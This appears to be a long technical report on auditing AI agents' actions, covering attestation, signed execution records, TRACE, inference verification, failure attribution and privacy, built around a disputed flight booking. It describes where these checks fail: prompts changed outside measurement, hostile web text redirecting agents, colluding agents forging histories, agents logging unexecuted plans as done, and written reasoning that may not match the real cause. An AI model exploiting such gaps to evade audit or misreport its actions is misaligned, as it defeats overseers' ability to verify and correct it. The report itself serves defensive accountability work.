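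5. The verifier signs an attestation result, which states whether the software passed and includes the agent's public key.
6. The agent signs its action records with the matching private key and attaches the result.

The random number stops the agency from saving a report, changing the software and then presenting the old report. Including the public key prevents another trick, in which an approved copy of the agent answers the verifier while an altered copy on another server does the work. The altered copy doesn't have the private key, so it can't sign matching records. But this protection fails if the approved copy will sign anything the altered one sends it.

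An ECT must use the agent's identity key, so the agency's issuer would have to put the attested public key in the WIT. The ECT has no standard field for an attestation result, but the agency could add a hash of the result to `ext`.

Kühlewind and Birkholz let an action record contain the attestation evidence, the attestation result or a reference to either. If no evidence is available, the record can include a note of that, which helps an auditor distinguish an agent that never had attestation from one whose evidence somebody removed.

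The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a general format for attestation claims, became a proposed standard in 2025 as RFC 9711. Two formats for the verifier's results were still working-group drafts in May 2026, according to the references in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026).

### A changed prompt that attestation detects

Suppose the agency stores the system prompt in a file that the virtual machine measures as it starts. The register then works like a hash chain:

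```
r0 = starting value
r1 = H( r0, hash of the agent's program )
r2 = H( r1, hash of the system prompt )
r3 = H( r2, hash of the settings file )
```

The verifier has a reference value for r3. At 09:00, someone adds the instruction about commissions and restarts the agent. The prompt's hash changes, which changes r2 and r3. When the verifier checks the agent at 10:00, r3 doesn't match the reference value, so the agent gets no passing result. If the airline requires a passing result, it can refuse the booking.

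The final value shows that something changed but not what. The machine can also send a list of the individual hashes, which the verifier recombines to confirm that they produce r3. The list would show that only the prompt differed from the approved version.

The result is only as useful as the reference values the verifier checks against. If the agency supplies them, the verifier confirms only that the agent ran what the agency approved, which may include the commission instruction. To rule that out, an outsider would need to read the prompt or rely on an independent reviewer who had read it and published its hash. Kühlewind and Birkholz say a single verifier isn't enough where it might be compromised, and they call for checking the evidence again against independent reference values.

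### A changed prompt that attestation misses

The agency might keep the prompt on a configuration server so that staff can edit it without releasing a new version of the agent. The agent would then fetch the prompt after starting, and the virtual machine would measure only the program and the settings.

| Time | Event | Would the agent pass attestation? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent starts and fetches the approved prompt | Yes |
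| 09:30 | The verifier issues a result | Yes |
| 09:45 | Someone adds the commission instruction on the server | Yes |
| 09:46 | The agent fetches the new prompt | Yes |
| 10:00 | The agent requests a business-class fare | Yes |

Checking more often wouldn't help, because the evidence, though accurate, doesn't cover the prompt. A new challenge at 10:00 would produce the same measurements, since neither the program nor the settings have changed.

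The agency could fix this by having the measured program hash every prompt before using it and add the hash to the register. Each legitimate edit to a prompt would then need a new reference value. A simpler option is to build a reviewer's public key into the program and have the program reject any prompt that the reviewer hasn't signed. The program could also put the prompt's hash in every action record, and an auditor would have good reason to trust that hash because attested code calculated it.

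Web pages, messages and other text that the agent reads while working could also contain malicious instructions, and nobody can prepare a reference value for a page that the agent hasn't visited yet. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead proposes a system for agents on supercomputers, called AEGIS, which attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy limits derived from its authorised job. If the booking agent had a limit of 150 euros, such a system could detect a booking above that limit, whatever had caused it. It would miss a changed prompt that made the agent choose a worse fare below the limit.

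### Attesting the recorder

Companies could attest the recorder instead of the agent. A recorder can be a small program that changes rarely, so its reference values would be much easier to maintain. The recorder could save the prompt along with the agent's actions. This would leave evidence of the 09:45 edit without requiring anyone to approve every prompt in advance.

In a May 2026 reply to Birkholz on the RATS mailing list, Tom Sato described a design in which a component separate from the agent and its operator signs the audit record. Attestation ties the component's signing key to the environment in which the component runs. Sato presents this as a defence against a compromised agent that forges or drops its own records. Like any recorder, the component can miss calls that don't pass through it.

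Sato also suggests using epoch markers, another RATS proposal, when auditors compare records from several companies. These give the companies a shared reference for how recent their evidence is, without requiring synchronized clocks. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), an Internet-Draft on recording agents' conversations, aims to use RATS evidence to show how a conversation was recorded.

### What TRACE binds together

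TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) combines several of these pieces in one signed record. It comes from OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, which means running software in protected memory. According to Kainan and Hershman, version 0.2 binds together the model's identity, a runtime measurement, the policy, a data class and a hash of the tool transcript. The sample record published with *TRACE v0.1* shows an example of each.

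| Part | Value in the sample | What an auditor also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-6`, with a version and a hash of the weights | A trusted source for the correct hash |
| Runtime | AMD's SEV-SNP platform and a SHA-384 measurement | Reference values for the software |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, version 1.2.0, in `enforce` mode | The rules themselves |
| Data class | `confidential` | The company's definition of the term |
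| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | The transcript |

The record also has the agent's SPIFFE ID, a public key, the verifier's judgement and a link to an entry in a transparency log. It uses the EAT format, and an auditor can check it without contacting the issuer.

In the flight dispute, the policy could contain the 150-euro limit and the transcript could show which cabin the agent requested. But the sample has no separate field for the system prompt, so a record like this would not show the 09:45 edit either, unless the agency included the prompt in the measured software or the policy.

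The transcript may also omit some calls, since TRACE's reference software enforces policy where an agent calls tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is common, but agents can connect to tools in other ways.

TRACE is still a draft. OPAQUE introduced it in June 2026 as a developer preview that might undergo breaking changes before version 1.0. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governing the specification, and named AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi as OPAQUE's collaborators. In October, Kainan and Hershman described version 0.2 as a pre-ratification draft.

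It isn't clear who will run the technical work. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as its host, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements. The package had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but automated systems can download it repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many companies use TRACE.

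### When another company runs the model

Many agents can't record a hash of the model's weights, as the TRACE sample does. For example, a company that calls Claude through Anthropic's API can't calculate the hash because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. The company can attest its own program and settings, which would show that the agent was configured to request `claude-sonnet-4-6`. The encrypted connection would show that the agent reached Anthropic's server, but not which model wrote the answer. Any model name in the answer is Anthropic's own statement.

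Kainan and Hershman's log format has separate fields for the model the agent requested and the model the supplier used. Both are optional, to be filled in "if known". In their example, a session from April 2026 used a model whose name ends in 20260701, which looks like a date in July, after the session. The values are only illustrations, but a real log could contain the same error and still have a valid signature.

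To close the gap, the supplier would have to attest its own servers, including the graphics chips that run the model, and provide a hash of the weights. Customers could then check, without seeing the weights, that the supplier was using the same ones in December as in June. They would still have to trust the supplier about which model the weights belonged to.

Companies that run an open-weight model themselves can hash the weights as the model loads. They need to do this because controlling the servers isn't evidence of what ran on them. TII (2026) argues that when governments want AI systems on their own territory, using their own infrastructure establishes where the computation happens, but not whether the approved model and policies stayed in force.

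### Running the model again

Someone who has the model's weights can also check an answer by running the model again on the same input and comparing the results. These often differ slightly even when nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which can change with the type of chip or the number of users. A tiny difference can change one word, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

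*DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, describes a test of whether a supplier ran the model it claimed to run. The supplier and the checker use the same random seed, which fixes the model's random choices. The checker runs the supplier's answer through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each token (a word or part of a word) is from the one the trusted copy would have chosen. The test allows for the few small differences that rounding causes, but secretly compressing the weights to save money would cause more.

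With up to 300 tokens of output, the test distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999. So, for one sample from each, it would assign the compressed model's sample the higher suspicion score more than 999 times in 1,000. The test adds no work for the supplier, but the checker has to run the model.

The false-alarm rate depends on where the checker sets the threshold, so the AUC alone doesn't determine it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a company that checked a million honest answers would wrongly flag about 1,000. A fare request might be only 40 tokens long, so the checker would probably have to combine several before reaching a conclusion.

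In *TOPLOC* (2025), by Ong and colleagues, the supplier instead saves a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. In tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. It could therefore expose the 09:45 edit if the checker had the approved prompt. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 4 KB for a 500-token answer. But a dishonest supplier could write the answer with a small model and then run the large model over it once to make the fingerprint. A shared random seed makes this harder to hide, because the small model's words would often differ from those the large model would produce with the same seed.

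Both methods need the model's weights and the full input, not just the input's hash. An outsider can therefore check an open-weight model, but the supplier of a closed model would have to let an auditor run the test.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier can keep the weights secret. It publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it can then prove that the committed weights gave this output for this input. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the supplier first has to convert the model's arithmetic to whole numbers. The calculation is then exact, so the checker doesn't need a tolerance for rounding. If the cryptography is secure, a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

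Producing the proof takes much longer than running the model. *zkGPT* (2025), by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a system that could prove a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, while an ordinary run takes a fraction of a second. The system was up to 185 times faster than an earlier general-purpose one, but GPT-2 is a 2019 model with only about 120 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 2024 system zkLLM took up to 15 minutes.

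At those speeds, proving every step an agent takes would be impractical, but proving a few disputed answers could be practical. The supplier could produce a proof months later if it had kept the weights and the full input. However, it must have committed to the model before the dispute, or it could commit to whichever model gave the most convenient answer.

### What attestation still relies on

An airline that accepts attestation no longer has to take the agency's word for what ran, but it has to trust the chip maker. Anyone who controlled the maker's certification key could certify a signing key that wasn't in a real chip and use it to sign valid evidence for software that never ran.

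The hardware can also leak secrets. Other software on the same machine may infer them from timing or patterns of memory use. Someone with physical access can read the traffic between the processor and its memory, or disturb the power supply to cause errors they can exploit. Firmware bugs can also expose secrets. In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, researchers read memory traffic with equipment costing less than $1,000 and extracted attestation keys from an up-to-date Intel server.

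Chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. This matters more in a dispute than in ordinary cloud security, where the main concern is an outsider. If the booking agency owns the server, it has physical access, plenty of time and a reason to forge evidence. The airline should therefore give more weight to attestation from a large cloud provider's data centre, if it can confirm that the machine was there.

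Keys built into chips are also harder to replace than keys in software if a signature algorithm weakens. TII is contributing post-quantum cryptography to TRACE so that TRACE records stay trustworthy for as long as companies keep them.

Correct measurements don't guarantee good decisions, either. An approved model with an approved prompt could still misinterpret the word "cheap", and Kühlewind and Birkholz list model alignment among the problems their architecture doesn't solve.

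## What the records cannot establish about agent behaviour

The user with the business-class ticket demands a refund, and the three companies hand over their records. The user's agent had interpreted "cheap" as economy class for at most 150 euros, but the ticket cost 900. The agency says its agent ordered economy, and the airline says it received an order for business class. How much an investigator can settle depends on which records the companies kept.

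### The dispute with the agents' own records

With ECTs alone, the investigator has three signed records and the data behind their hashes.

| `jti` | Agent whose key signed it | `exec_act` | `par` | Data that matches the hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `trip-1` | The user's | `request_booking` | None | Output: economy, at most 150 euros |
| `trip-2` | The agency's | `order_ticket` | `trip-1` | Output: economy, 120 euros |
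| `trip-3` | The airline's | `issue_ticket` | `trip-2` | Input: business, 900 euros |

All three records pass the ECT checks, which prove that someone with each agent's key signed that agent's record, so none of the companies can now easily change its account. Everything else in the records is an unverified claim. The agency's agent may have ordered business class and recorded economy. The airline's agent may have received an economy order and sold the more expensive seat. The company behind the user's agent may have recorded a price limit that the agent never sent. Someone in control of a gateway may also have changed the order in transit, without anyone who signed a record lying.

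Nennemann acknowledges that an ECT doesn't verify that the task happened as described, that the hashes match the data the agent processed, or that the agent did the task faithfully.

### The dispute with service records added

Now suppose the airline's booking system also kept the agency's HTTP request, with a signature that covers the body. The body contains an order for business class at 900 euros. The signature proves that someone with the agency's key signed this order and that no gateway changed it afterwards. A payment provider's record confirms that the agency paid 900 euros. The agency's ECT was therefore false, unless its agent placed two orders and recorded only one.

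The records limit what either company could lie about, but they don't rule out lying. The agency can still claim that somebody stole its key, or that the airline offered only business class. The airline didn't sign the list of fares it sent, so any list it produces now is only its own claim.

This evidence exists only because the airline kept it, and the architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose has no way to handle a service that refuses to keep records. If the airline had kept nothing, the investigator would have only two conflicting ECTs and a payment of 900 euros, which together don't show who chose the cabin.

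### The dispute with attestation and a log added

In the best case, the agency's agent also ran in an attested environment that generated its key, and a transparency log issued a receipt for every record at the time. Those records include the airline's fare list, which shows an economy seat at 120 euros.

If the hardware is secure, attestation proves that the approved program and prompt ran, and makes it unlikely that the key was stolen. The receipts prove that nobody wrote the ECT or the fare list in response to the complaint. The airline could have registered a false list, but only if it planned the deception before the dispute began. The agency could have forged the attestation if it owned the server and broke the hardware's protection.

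The agency's ECT is still false. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, attestation shows whether a record is authentic, and a transparency log shows whether it existed as claimed. A record can pass both checks even if its contents are wrong.

But the investigator now knows which program ran and can read it. Perhaps it computes `out_hash` from the model's planned order, then lets the model revise the order before sending it. That would explain the false record without anyone having lied. Agents also sometimes plan an action without executing it, which was one of the patterns in the 1,244 explained failures that *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected from 347 test environments. A program that recorded plans as completed tasks would sign a false record each time this happened.

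The investigator can now tell the user that the agency's agent ordered the wrong ticket, but not why the model changed its order.

### Six gaps and their partial remedies

| Gap | Example | Partial remedy | Where the remedy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement, correctly signed | The agency's ECT describes an economy order | The airline's record of the same order | The airline may be wrong or lying too |
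| An action never recorded | The agent buys a second ticket and issues no ECT | A record by a service that every purchase must pass through | The agent can buy by another route |
| A real parent left out of `par` | The agent read a 120-euro quote and didn't list it | A search for records addressed to the agent that no later record cites | The quote may have arrived without affecting the choice |
| Colluding agents | The agency and the airline invent the same fare | A record from an outsider, such as the payment provider | The outsider sees only part of the deal, or joins in |
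| A stolen key | A thief orders the ticket in the agency's name | Keys in protected hardware, quick revocation and independently dated records | The thief acts before anyone notices |
| An agent misled by hostile text | A fare page contains instructions aimed at agents | A copy of everything the agent read, and tight spending limits | The harm stays within the limits |

Nennemann concedes that no mechanism can force an agent to declare all its parents. The search in the table works because the record of the 120-euro quote names the agency's agent in `aud`. However, agents routinely discard quotes, so most of the records it finds will not indicate wrongdoing.

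Nennemann also admits that colluding agents could create a false history. Co-signed links offer little protection against this, since both signers are willing to sign false records. A transparency log helps more, because the agency and the airline would have to agree on the false history before they knew that anyone would complain.

Dishonest companies could also exploit the possibility of theft. The agency could disown a genuine order by claiming that a thief placed it. Nennemann recommends flagging records from before a revocation, but the flag doesn't show whether a thief placed the order, so the arbitrator has to decide whether to believe the claim. Attestation could help the arbitrator decide. Theft is more plausible if the agency's other orders that day came with attestation results and the disputed one didn't.

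Hostile text can redirect an agent without making any of its records false. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites benchmarks that test how untrusted content can do this to agents that use tools. The records may correctly show that the right agent placed an order, that it had permission, and that the steps happened in the sequence recorded. The signature is also valid, because the program signs whatever the model decides. To find the cause, an investigator needs the text the agent read, and `inp_hash` covers that text only if the developer counted web pages as input. The page may also have changed since the agent read it.

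Hostile text may not be the only cause of a failure. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, can report several causes for one failure, including prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that the model reads), tampered tools and poor planning. In the flight dispute, it might list both the fare page and the agency's failure to enforce the price limit.

### Whether ledgers and workflow checks reveal omissions

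A defender of ECTs might argue that Nennemann's safeguards against collusion also solve the problem of omissions. Those safeguards are an independent ledger operator, several copies of the ledger to compare, and outside checks against the expected workflow.

An independent ledger operator has no reason to delete a record for the agency, and comparing copies reveals a record that one of them dropped. But neither safeguard can reveal a record that the agent never submitted. The workflow check is better at finding these omissions because the auditor starts with a list of the records that should exist. If every trade needs a compliance check and the ledger has a trade without one, the auditor will notice.

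The workflow check finds only steps that the auditor knew to expect. If the bank's execution agent also sent the client list to an outsider and issued no record, the ledger would still contain the four expected records. Agents also make the expected steps hard to define. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a task can have many valid solutions and that the same system can take very different routes through it. An auditor who allows for all these routes will miss more omissions.

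The defender's reply works when every action has to pass through a service that records it, like the mail gateway in Zhao's example. If the agency's agents can pay only through one provider, and that provider lists 41 ticket payments for November while the ledger has 40 purchase records, comparing the two shows which record is missing.

Comparing the payment provider's records with the ledger fails when agents have another way to pay, such as a customer's saved card in a browser. Both might then show 40 purchases and omit a forty-first. The auditor can therefore conclude that every payment through the account with that provider has a record, but not that every purchase does. Execution records alone can't establish the latter, however many there are, so the auditor also needs evidence from the company's configuration of what the agents could reach, such as accounts, websites and networks.

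Public descriptions of agent systems rarely show this kind of independent checking. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and other public documents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only four clearly showed a validator independent of the agent. The sample wasn't representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish.

### Finding the agent and step behind a failure

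Even complete and accurate records may not explain a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find the cause of a failure in its log. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. All but one of these systems are teams that an algorithm assembled for a single task. The other was built by hand and has much longer logs.

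Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the "decisive error" in each log. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several, the experts chose the earliest. The labelling took about 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

The researchers tried three ways of presenting the logs to a model. Giving it the whole log at once was best for finding the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going through the log one step at a time was best for finding the step, with 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the step in about 12% of cases.

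Results improved considerably in 2026. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave the Who&When logs to newer models. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that searches along the dependencies between steps. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activations of a language model reading the logs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures that includes what each agent received and produced. The table gives the best results from these four studies.

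| Logs | Target | Accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated teams | Agent | 68.0% | *FALAT* |
| Who&When, generated teams | Step | 52.4% | GPT-5.6 Terra, tested by Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-crafted system | Agent | 82.1% | Claude Opus 5, tested by Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-crafted system | Step | 39.3% | Claude Opus 4.8, tested by Zheng and colleagues |
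| TraceElephant | Agent | 66.7% | An investigating agent that could rerun the system, by Chen and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | Step | 33.3% | The same |
| AFTraj-2K | Step | 84.1% | The classifier by Jin and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro | Step | 91.4% | The same |

The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a test set of only 63 generated and 28 hand-crafted logs, so one log would change the hand-crafted figures by 3.6 points. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% for agents and 50.0% for steps on two sets of logs with irrelevant details filtered out.

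The two highest scores in the table are probably a poor guide to real disputes. Researchers inserted all the errors in Who&When Pro and about two thirds of those in the AFTraj test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that inserted errors can be recognisable from their wording. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a simple classifier that read the reasoning one step at a time found the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs. It never compared steps with each other, which someone checking a booking would have to do. On AFTraj, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the errors agents made on their own.

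Ordinary monitoring data may be even less informative than conversation logs. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) inserted ten types of fault, such as failed tools and corrupted results, into five agent systems. DeepSeek-v4-pro identified the type of fault from the monitoring data in only 24.8% of cases.

Failures are much easier to trace when the records include what the agent received. Chen and colleagues used an investigating agent that found the step responsible in 17% of the TraceElephant failures when it had only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when it also had the inputs and the system's configuration. They also estimate that developers can't reliably diagnose at least 21% of the Who&When cases from the outputs alone. A company that wants to explain failures therefore has to keep the prompts, messages and tool results, not just their hashes.

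### Disagreement about the decisive step

Some of the apparent errors in these studies may be reasonable answers. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled the steps that led to failure in 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst blames an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that acceptable and blames a later step.

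According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. That criticism seems fair, but it doesn't help an arbitrator decide which company pays.

Even when a log is read correctly, which agent is held responsible also depends on the rule for assigning responsibility. Suppose the user's agent passed on "cheap" without a number, the agency's agent chose the 900-euro fare, and the agency's price-checking agent let it through. Under the rule that Zhang and colleagues used, the user's agent is responsible if a number would have prevented the mistake, because its error came first. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the price checker is responsible, because a failure isn't decisive while another agent still has the job of catching it.

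### Why a rerun may not reproduce the action

A log shows what came before a failure, but not which of those events contributed to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader of a transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that happened at the same time. They want investigators to restore the agent to an earlier state, change one thing in its history and let it continue. For example, if an agent chose business class with a message praising flexible tickets in its history, an investigator could remove the message and see whether the agent made the same choice.

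The agent may make a different choice when rerun, even if nothing has changed, because models usually generate text partly at random and small rounding differences can change an answer. The supplier may also have updated the model since the booking, and the fares will almost certainly be different.

Restoring the state exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this without a language model, using a fixed set of rules that called simulated tools. The tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one test and 20% in the other. They restored 24 saved states five times each. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in nine states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one.

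The saved states left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run. Before this fix, an investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have wrongly concluded that the rerun was faithful. The final results were the same in every case, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed the error either.

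Exact replay may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. The investigator can instead run the task many times with the message and many times without it. If the agent chose business class in 40 of 50 runs with the message and 3 of 50 without it, the message makes that choice more likely. But it might not have caused this purchase, since the agent sometimes chooses business class without it. The result also applies only to the model the investigator tested, which may not be the one that made the booking.

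### What recorded reasoning can reveal

Many logs include reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. The booking agent might have written that it was choosing business class because the user needed a refundable ticket. That could be the real reason, or it could be plausible but have little to do with the choice. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also write the explanation used to justify the action.

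Zheng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a model's text can leave out relevant information that is present in its internal activations. They asked small open models which step in a log had caused the failure, and also trained a simple classifier to find that step from the models' activations. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found the right step in 14.3% of the generated logs with the best of three prompts, while the classifier using its activations found it in 47.6%.

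These models were judging other agents' logs, not explaining their own decisions, and a model doesn't necessarily use all the information a classifier can find in it. Still, the result is a good reason to treat written reasoning as a lead rather than a full account of a decision. If the agent wrote that the user needed a refundable ticket, the investigator can check whether anyone asked for one. In this case the ticket was non-cancellable, so the stated reason would be wrong whatever caused the choice.

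### Attribution, compliance, intent and fault

The refund claim raises four separate questions, and software can answer some of them much better than others.

| Question | In the flight dispute | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Did the agency's agent place the order? | Mostly. It can verify whose key signed the order, but not who was using the key. |
| Compliance with permission | Could the agent spend 900 euros? | Yes, if the permission has a price limit and a reliable record has the price. |
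| Match with the user's intent | Is this the ticket the user wanted? | Only the parts that somebody turned into explicit conditions. |
| Fault | Who should pay? | Only if the parties agreed on precise rules beforehand. |

To check whether an agent complied with its permissions, the investigator needs the delegation token or a Permit as well as the ECTs. An agent can comply without doing what the user intended. If the user had let the agent spend up to 1,000 euros on any trip, the 900-euro ticket would be within the permission but still not cheap. An agent could also exceed a limit of 150 euros by spending 155 on exactly the flight the user wanted.

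Asking the user afterwards won't establish what they intended, because they now have a refund at stake. A language model could give an opinion on whether 900 euros is cheap, but the word is ambiguous. The user's agent could avoid much of this problem by asking the user to confirm a class and a maximum price before it delegates the booking.

Fault depends on rules that aren't in the records. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes linking an AI's action to a person as a necessary first step towards holding anyone liable. That person may still not be liable under the law. In the flight dispute, the signed order can be traced to the agency, but a contract may require the agency's software supplier to pay for such errors, or the user may have accepted terms that exclude refunds.

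Software can assign fault if people have already turned the rules for assigning it into yes-or-no tests. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems build customer-support agents, applies such tests in a fixed order. If the benchmark's test equipment failed, the result doesn't count. If the support agent lacked a rule it needed, the builder is at fault. If the support agent had all the rules it needed but never asked the customer for a decisive detail, the support agent is at fault.

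Travel companies could agree on something similar. The agency might pay whenever its signed order exceeds the user's price limit, and the airline might pay whenever it issues a ticket that differs from the signed order. Under those rules, the agency would owe the refund here, and nobody would need to find out why the model's choice changed. Someone would still have to hear the cases that the rules don't cover. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 documents and found a clear way for people to challenge an agent's action in only one.

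## Privacy, retention and legal record-keeping

Each extra record that helps the investigator in the flight dispute also exposes more information about the user. Much of this information comes from the links between records, so a company can't protect the user just by keeping prompts and fares out of the log.

### What the links reveal

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange medical treatment in another city. The agent makes an appointment, requests a flight and asks for an insurance quote. The resulting ECTs contain no medical data:

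| Time | Signed by | Addressed to | `exec_act` | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The user's agent | `spiffe://cancer-clinic.example/agent/desk` | `request_appointment` | None |
| 09:04 | The clinic's agent | The user's agent | `confirm_appointment` | The 09:00 record |
| 09:05 | The user's agent | The booking agency's agent | `request_booking` | The 09:04 record |
| 09:06 | The user's agent | An insurer's agent | `request_quote` | The 09:04 record |

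Anyone with all four records can guess that the user is flying to a cancer clinic and looked for insurance only after the clinic had confirmed. Nennemann acknowledges that ECTs necessarily reveal which agents acted, what they did and when, but says they are designed not to reveal personally identifiable information. That may be true of an agent with thousands of customers, but if an agent works for one person, its name effectively identifies that person.

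Even without a shared ledger, the booking agency would learn about the clinic, because the clinic's record has to travel with the booking request. The clinic would also learn which agency the user was dealing with, because it must name the agency in `aud`. The user's agent could prevent both disclosures by leaving the clinic's record out of `par`, but an investigator then couldn't see why the agent chose that date.

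The identifiers in the auditing architecture similarly disclose information when they reach another company. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that the trace identifier reveals that a larger job exists and roughly how big it is. The delegation chain gives the name or pseudonym of every earlier agent, and the parent identifiers show how the work branched. Ordinary debugging traces use the same kinds of identifier, and Kühlewind and Birkholz write that people routinely use such traces to profile accounts and scout systems for attack.

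### Tracking people through their agents

In December 2026, Flanagan warned that services could use agents' identifiers to connect a person's activities in different parts of their life, much as trackers follow people across websites. An agent's requests can also reveal what the person wanted, their constraints, and which decisions they were willing to delegate. Flanagan compares visiting a few airline websites with telling an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. None of the companies needs all of that information, but someone who could combine their records might obtain it. Even the details a service collects to decide whether to trust an agent could identify its user.

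Many AI chat services already share this kind of information with trackers. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, examined 42 chat platforms and traced each data flow to the user action that triggered it. They found that 21 leaked conversation titles to outside trackers and nine leaked prompts word for word. Many also sent users' email addresses, which lets a tracker connect a conversation to a person. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, studied the websites and mobile apps of nine services and found similar leaks, often with an identifier that stays the same over time. Some services also made conversations available to anyone with the link, so trackers that received the link could read the whole conversation.

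Neither study covered execution records, so neither is evidence that anyone has tracked people through trace identifiers. But a company that shares its users' conversation titles with trackers probably won't protect trace identifiers more carefully.

### The hashes of "test" and "foo"

Nennemann describes the input and output hashes in an ECT as a way to check data "without revealing the data itself". The hashes of "test" and "foo" in the draft's own example show when this fails:

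```
"test"
  hexadecimal:  9f86d081884c7d659a2feaa0c55ad015a3bf4f1b2b0b822cd15d6c15b0f00a08
  in the ECT:   n4bQgYhMfWWaL-qgxVrQFaO_TxsrC4Is0V1sFbDwCgg

"foo"
  hexadecimal:  2c26b46b68ffc68ff99b453c1d30413413422d706483bfa0f98a5e886266e7ae
  in the ECT:   LCa0a2j_xo_5m0U8HTBBNBNCLXBkg7-g-YpeiGJm564
```

On most Linux computers, the command `printf 'test' | sha256sum` produces the first hexadecimal value. The ECT contains the same 32 bytes in Base64url, where the first three bytes, 9f 86 d0, become `n4bQ`. Although SHA-256 can't be reversed, anyone with the hash can find "test" by hashing likely words until one matches.

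Real data can be as predictable as the placeholders "test" and "foo". If the output of a medical task is either "positive" or "negative", an attacker needs at most two guesses. A fare search between any two of 1,000 airports, with four cabins and 365 dates, has about 1.5 billion possible requests, and a modern graphics card can try more than a billion hashes a second. The attacker must know the exact format of the request, but so does every company that exchanges such requests with the agency. Even without guessing, an observer can tell when two customers made the same search, because the hashes are identical. Nennemann's claim is therefore reasonable for a long, unpredictable document but wrong for short or standardised data.

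A secret random value, called a salt, prevents guessing:

```
salt         = 32 new random bytes
salted hash  = SHA-256( salt followed by "positive" )
```

The agent stores the salt with the result, away from the ledger. Someone who has only the hash would have to guess the salt as well as the result, which is infeasible. An auditor who receives both can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger. The agent can't later claim that the result was "negative", because finding another salt that gave the same hash would mean breaking SHA-256.

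Each record needs its own salt. If the agent reused a salt, an auditor who received it for one record could guess the contents of the others.

Salts make tracing somewhat harder. An investigator can no longer match one agent's output to the next agent's input just by comparing `out_hash` with `inp_hash`, and if the company loses a salt, nobody can check the hash made with it. ECTs would also need a small change, because Nennemann defines both fields as hashes of the data alone. For now, a company could leave out these optional fields and put salted hashes in `ext`.

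### What privacy measures cost an investigator

Salts protect only the content. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several ways to hide the content and the links, and Nennemann recommends restricting access to the ledger.

| Measure | What it hides | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the content outside the log and register only a hash | Prompts, replies and results | The company that holds the content can lose it or refuse to hand it over |
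| Encrypt the trace identifier to a named auditor | Which records belong to the same job | Nobody but that auditor can connect the records |
| Use a different identifier for each service | That two services dealt with the same job or person | Somebody must keep a list that matches the identifiers, and be willing to share it |
| Replace the delegation chain with a meaningless identifier when a request leaves the company | The agents that took part earlier | Outsiders depend on the company to say what the identifier stands for |
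| Let only authorised auditors read the ledger | The whole record, from everyone else | The user may need the company's permission to see their own case |

The agent has to encrypt the trace identifier again for each service, producing different encrypted text each time. If the text were always the same, services could compare it and use it for tracking, just as they could use the original identifier.

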